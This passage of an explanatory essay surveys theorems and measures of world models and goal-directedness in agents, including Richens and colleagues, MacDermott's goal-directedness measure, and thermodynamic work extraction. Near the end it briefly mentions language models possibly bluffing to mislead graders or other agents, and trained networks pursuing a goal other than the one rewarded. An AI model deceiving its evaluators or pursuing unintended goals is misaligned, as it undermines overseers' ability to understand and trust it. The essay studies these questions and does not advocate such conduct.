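The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, every state is reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the current state in full and follows a deterministic policy. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen at some point and turning on the dishwasher in the next step, or a choice between several sequences. For every goal with up to n subgoals in a sequence, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

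Suppose a robot pushes a stuck door that opens 30% of the time. An experimenter tells the robot that it can succeed in either of two ways: by turning left first and then having the door open at most r times in ten pushes, or by turning right first and then having it open more than r times. A perfect robot turns right when r is 2, because the chance of more than two openings is 62%. It turns left when r is 3, because the chance of at most three openings is 65%. From this switch alone, the experimenter can infer that each push has between about a 26% and a 36% chance of opening the door. Goals with more pushes narrow the range.

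In general, if P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the estimate is wrong by at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.3 and a perfect agent that can handle 101 subgoals, the error is at most 0.065. For an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals with 10,001 subgoals, the error is at most about 0.02. The bound is less informative for rare events. If P is 0.001, the bound for the perfect agent with 101 subgoals is 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself, so even a highly competent agent may contain little information about such events.

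Richens and colleagues tested the method on a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

They also proved that an agent judged only on the next state needs no such model, since it can succeed by knowing which action is most likely to work. A work-extracting engine needs accurate probabilities even for a single step, because of the logarithm in the work formula, whereas an agent scored on success or failure needs them only when its goals become long. For example, if a symbol is 0 with a probability of 80% and the engine's model assigns that 60%, the engine wastes energy on average, even though the model ranks the two symbols correctly.

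*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize their actions or can't see the whole state. For agents that randomize, the proof requires δ to be below one half. Otherwise an agent could choose between the two options in every either-or goal by tossing a coin, which would give it at least half the best success rate and reveal nothing.

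The theorem then holds even in a world where every state looks the same to the agent. In the proof, the agent's first action shows which half of the goal it rates as more likely. After that, it can move at random until it succeeds, perhaps without noticing that it has. This works because the goals refer to the real states and set no time limit. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an ideal agent wouldn't need to know the underlying world. Cifuentes thinks a penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false.

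### How this differs from memory matching

A tape-reading agent has to remember where it is in a pattern. The agent in Richens and colleagues' theorem sees the current state, so it needs no memory for this, but its policy must contain the rules by which states change. Memory matching also assumes that the agent does as well as the second law allows at one task, while the theorem about world models applies even to agents that fail often at many tasks. The theorem is therefore easier to apply to a trained network, which is never a perfect extractor but may be fairly good at thousands of tasks. The proof establishes that the policy contains a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

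The two results may not concern the same kind of model. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model of how an environment would respond to any actions from a model of what happens when one particular agent acts in it. In the paper's example, one action resets a hidden bit to the result of a coin toss, another leaves it unchanged, and the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit after each action.

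If each reading is wrong 10% of the time, an observer is 90% sure that the bit is 1 after one reading of 1, 98.8% sure after two, and 99.9% sure after three. The number of possible beliefs has no limit, so a full model of the environment needs infinitely many states. But the agent in the example always resets the bit after at most three readings, so a finite model is enough to predict everything that happens between this agent and its environment.

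The agent in Richens and colleagues' theorem needs a model of what would happen under different behaviors because it could be instructed to reach any state. An extractor with a fixed routine only needs to predict the results of that routine. On a tape, the two kinds of model are equivalent because actions don't affect later symbols. Researchers who find a predictive memory in a trained agent therefore can't assume that it covers what would happen if the agent behaved differently.

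Neither kind of model reveals a goal. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with two familiar problems. Planning derives a policy from an environment and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from an environment and a policy, usually with some ambiguity. Their method derives the environment from a policy and its goals, so the experimenter has to know the goals in advance. They also point out that an agent can use an accurate world model to pursue any well-defined objective. A network that contains such a model could therefore have almost any goal.

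### Any process can be written as two machines in a loop

The feedback universality theorem of Ehrlich and colleagues shows that two transducers in a loop can generate any pair of symbol sequences, whatever originally produced them. This undermines one possible defense of the abstract reading, that the transducer structure shared by ratchets and networks is itself connected with agency.

The proof uses a basic rule of probability. Suppose that someone records every day whether it rains in London (y) and in Paris (x). Given everything recorded so far, the probability of today's pair is

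P(y | past) × P(x | y, past).

One machine can use the first factor to produce London's weather from its memory. The other reads the result and uses the second factor to produce Paris's weather, which the first machine reads the next day. Neither needs information about the future, so each can be a transducer, though it may have to store the entire record. Together the machines generate weather with exactly the right statistics, and London and Paris become two "agents" that respond to each other. The analyst could equally well start with Paris, which would give a different pair of machines.

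Describing something as a transducer therefore doesn't show that it is an agent. When influence runs in only one direction, data can rule out a proposed division into separate machines, because a machine's outputs must not depend on inputs it hasn't yet received. Ehrlich and colleagues find no such test for loops. They consider a division more useful the simpler its parts are compared with the whole. Their transformers exploited that simplicity, and the weather in two cities might also divide into simpler parts.

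Behaviour also doesn't determine the machine that produces it, since infinitely many transducers can produce any given pattern of responses. In an example from Ehrlich and colleagues, a person, a lookup table or an AI program might give the same replies in a website's help window. If a goal must be represented inside a system, we can't tell from the replies alone whether the system has one.

The abstract reading survives this objection if it is limited to transducers that maximize some score. The theorems about ratchets concern only these transducers, and most transducers don't maximize any such score. But the score alone then determines which machines are interesting, so the reading also needs an account of where the score comes from.

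### Measuring goal-directedness directly

Some researchers have tried to measure goals without relying on memory or models. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) uses a behavioural definition, by which a mouse seeks cheese to the extent that assuming it does so helps predict its turns. The measure of this extent is called maximum entropy goal-directedness. To calculate it, the analyst supplies a utility function, which gives each outcome a value, and considers policies that reach various levels of average utility but are otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better the best-fitting of these policies predicts the system's choices than a uniformly random policy does.

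For a single choice, these policies give each action a probability proportional to exp(βU), as in Ortega and Braun's formula with no initial preference. A higher β means stronger pursuit of the goal. For a series of choices, an algorithm called soft value iteration computes the policies. Prediction accuracy has a single peak as β varies, so a simple search finds the best β.

Suppose that a mouse turns towards the cheese at 80% of the junctions in a maze, each of which offers two directions. If a turn towards the cheese is worth 1 and a turn away is worth 0, the best β is ln 4, and the score is

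0.8 log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.5) = 0.278 bits per turn.

A mouse that turned at random would score 0, and one that always turned towards the cheese would score 1.

The two formulas suggest a connection with ratchets, because both add the logarithm of the predicted probability to the logarithm of the number of options. If a tape had a 0 for each turn towards the cheese and a 1 for each turn away, an engine whose energy levels match the hypothesis that the mouse seeks cheese would extract the same 0.278 units of work per symbol. A hypothesis about a goal is one kind of predictive model, and the better it predicts, the more work the engine extracts.

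But the tape is useful only because someone recorded the turns in relation to the cheese. If the cheese were equally often on the left and on the right, a tape of left and right turns could look like fair coin tosses, and the engine would extract no work from it. Physics can put a value on the hypothesis that the mouse seeks cheese, but someone has to come up with that hypothesis first. A mouse that avoided cheese 80% of the time would get the same score for the opposite utility function, so the score means little unless it is reported with the goal.

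*Measuring Goal-Directedness* also gives a method for cases where the utility function is unknown. The analyst must still decide which utility functions to consider, because without any restriction almost any behaviour would fit some utility function, as with Ortega and Braun's U.

### Can anyone measure a goal objectively?

Besides a utility function, the analyst must supply a causal diagram that shows which variables are decisions and what they affect. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the answer depends too heavily on these choices to count as an objective property of the system. In one of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up there whichever way it turns, so random turns are as good as any others. MacDermott and colleagues prove that nothing can be goal-directed towards a utility it can't affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that whether the mouse affects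 its utility depends on how the analyst draws the diagram.

The example with two competing mice is closer to real uses of AI. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing to mislead the other. An observer can't tell which without knowing what each mouse expects the other to do. Language models that deal with users, graders and one another often present the same problem. The causal diagrams behind the measure were designed for a single agent, and in the versions for several agents, the calculations grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

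Rajcic and Søgaard also discuss later work by Everitt and colleagues, who separate a language model's willingness to pursue a goal from its ability to reach it. Everitt and colleagues first test what the model can do in controlled tasks, then calculate the best performance possible with those abilities and compare it with the model's actual performance. With this comparison, researchers no longer mistake inability for unwillingness. They must still choose the goal and the tasks used to measure ability.

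Looking inside a system doesn't avoid such choices either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task the network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that a goal can take so many forms inside a network that it leaves no recognizable signature.

This experiment is weak evidence about agents because sorting data points isn't pursuing an outcome. The classifier also saw only raw weights, whereas Arghal and colleagues found a map of the goal's position in a model's activations. A more persuasive point is that part of a goal can lie outside the system. A mouse that searches only for something yellow will reliably find cheese if nothing else in its maze is yellow. Langosco and colleagues' agent, which chose a yellow gem over a red line, suggests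 that the same can be true of trained networks.

Still, a goal that depends on an observer's framework isn't arbitrary. If two observers agree on a diagram and a utility function, they will get the same score for the same behaviour, and they can find that one hypothesis predicts better than another. Virgo and colleagues also hold that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that such measures may be useful tools.

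For much safety research, it is enough to know which hypothesis will keep predicting a network's behaviour when circumstances change. But tests such as moving the coin can distinguish only between hypotheses that someone has thought of, so they could miss a goal that no one has considered.

### What thermodynamics could still add

None of these theories includes a penalty for using memory. The regulator can have any number of internal states, the generally competent agent can store its world model in any form, and the measure of goal-directedness does not depend on how much the mouse remembers. In thermodynamics, the losses and gains from memory have the same unit, so they can be compared to determine when a record is worth keeping. This comparison showed that an agent in the environment with two actions loses more by recording its choices than it gains from better predictions.

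Such an account might also help distinguish a doorstop from a detective. A researcher could ask how much a system's memory improves its performance, after subtracting the energy the memory requires. By this measure, the best extractor of the golden mean process gains 0.251 units per symbol and a doorstop gains nothing. Someone could build a similar penalty without physics, but would have to choose its weight, much as engineers choose the weight of an entropy bonus. On a digital chip, taking the weight from physics would also be a choice, because the energy that thermodynamics requires per bit is a tiny part of the energy the chip uses.

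Physics might also supply an objective that no observer has to choose. Virgo and colleagues suggest several ways to remove the observer from their theory. One is to compare every possible goal by some numerical measure. Another is to let the good set contain the states in which the system still exists, which is close to the standard Hamidi and Deacon apply to living things. The work rate could contribute to this objective, because an organism that lives off regularities in its surroundings must keep extracting energy from them to survive.

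An observer would still have to decide where the agent ends. If the observer counts an agent and the environment that tidies its cells as one system, the gain in work may disappear. Measuring how much work a system extracts also doesn't show that extracting work is its goal, since the agents in the theory follow fixed rules and wouldn't adapt if circumstances changed.

An objective that comes from nature would be most useful for studying a system whose origins nobody knows. Engineers usually know which loss or grader shaped a trained network, but they don't know whether the network learned the goal they rewarded or a different one. Neither goal is likely to be extracting thermodynamic work.
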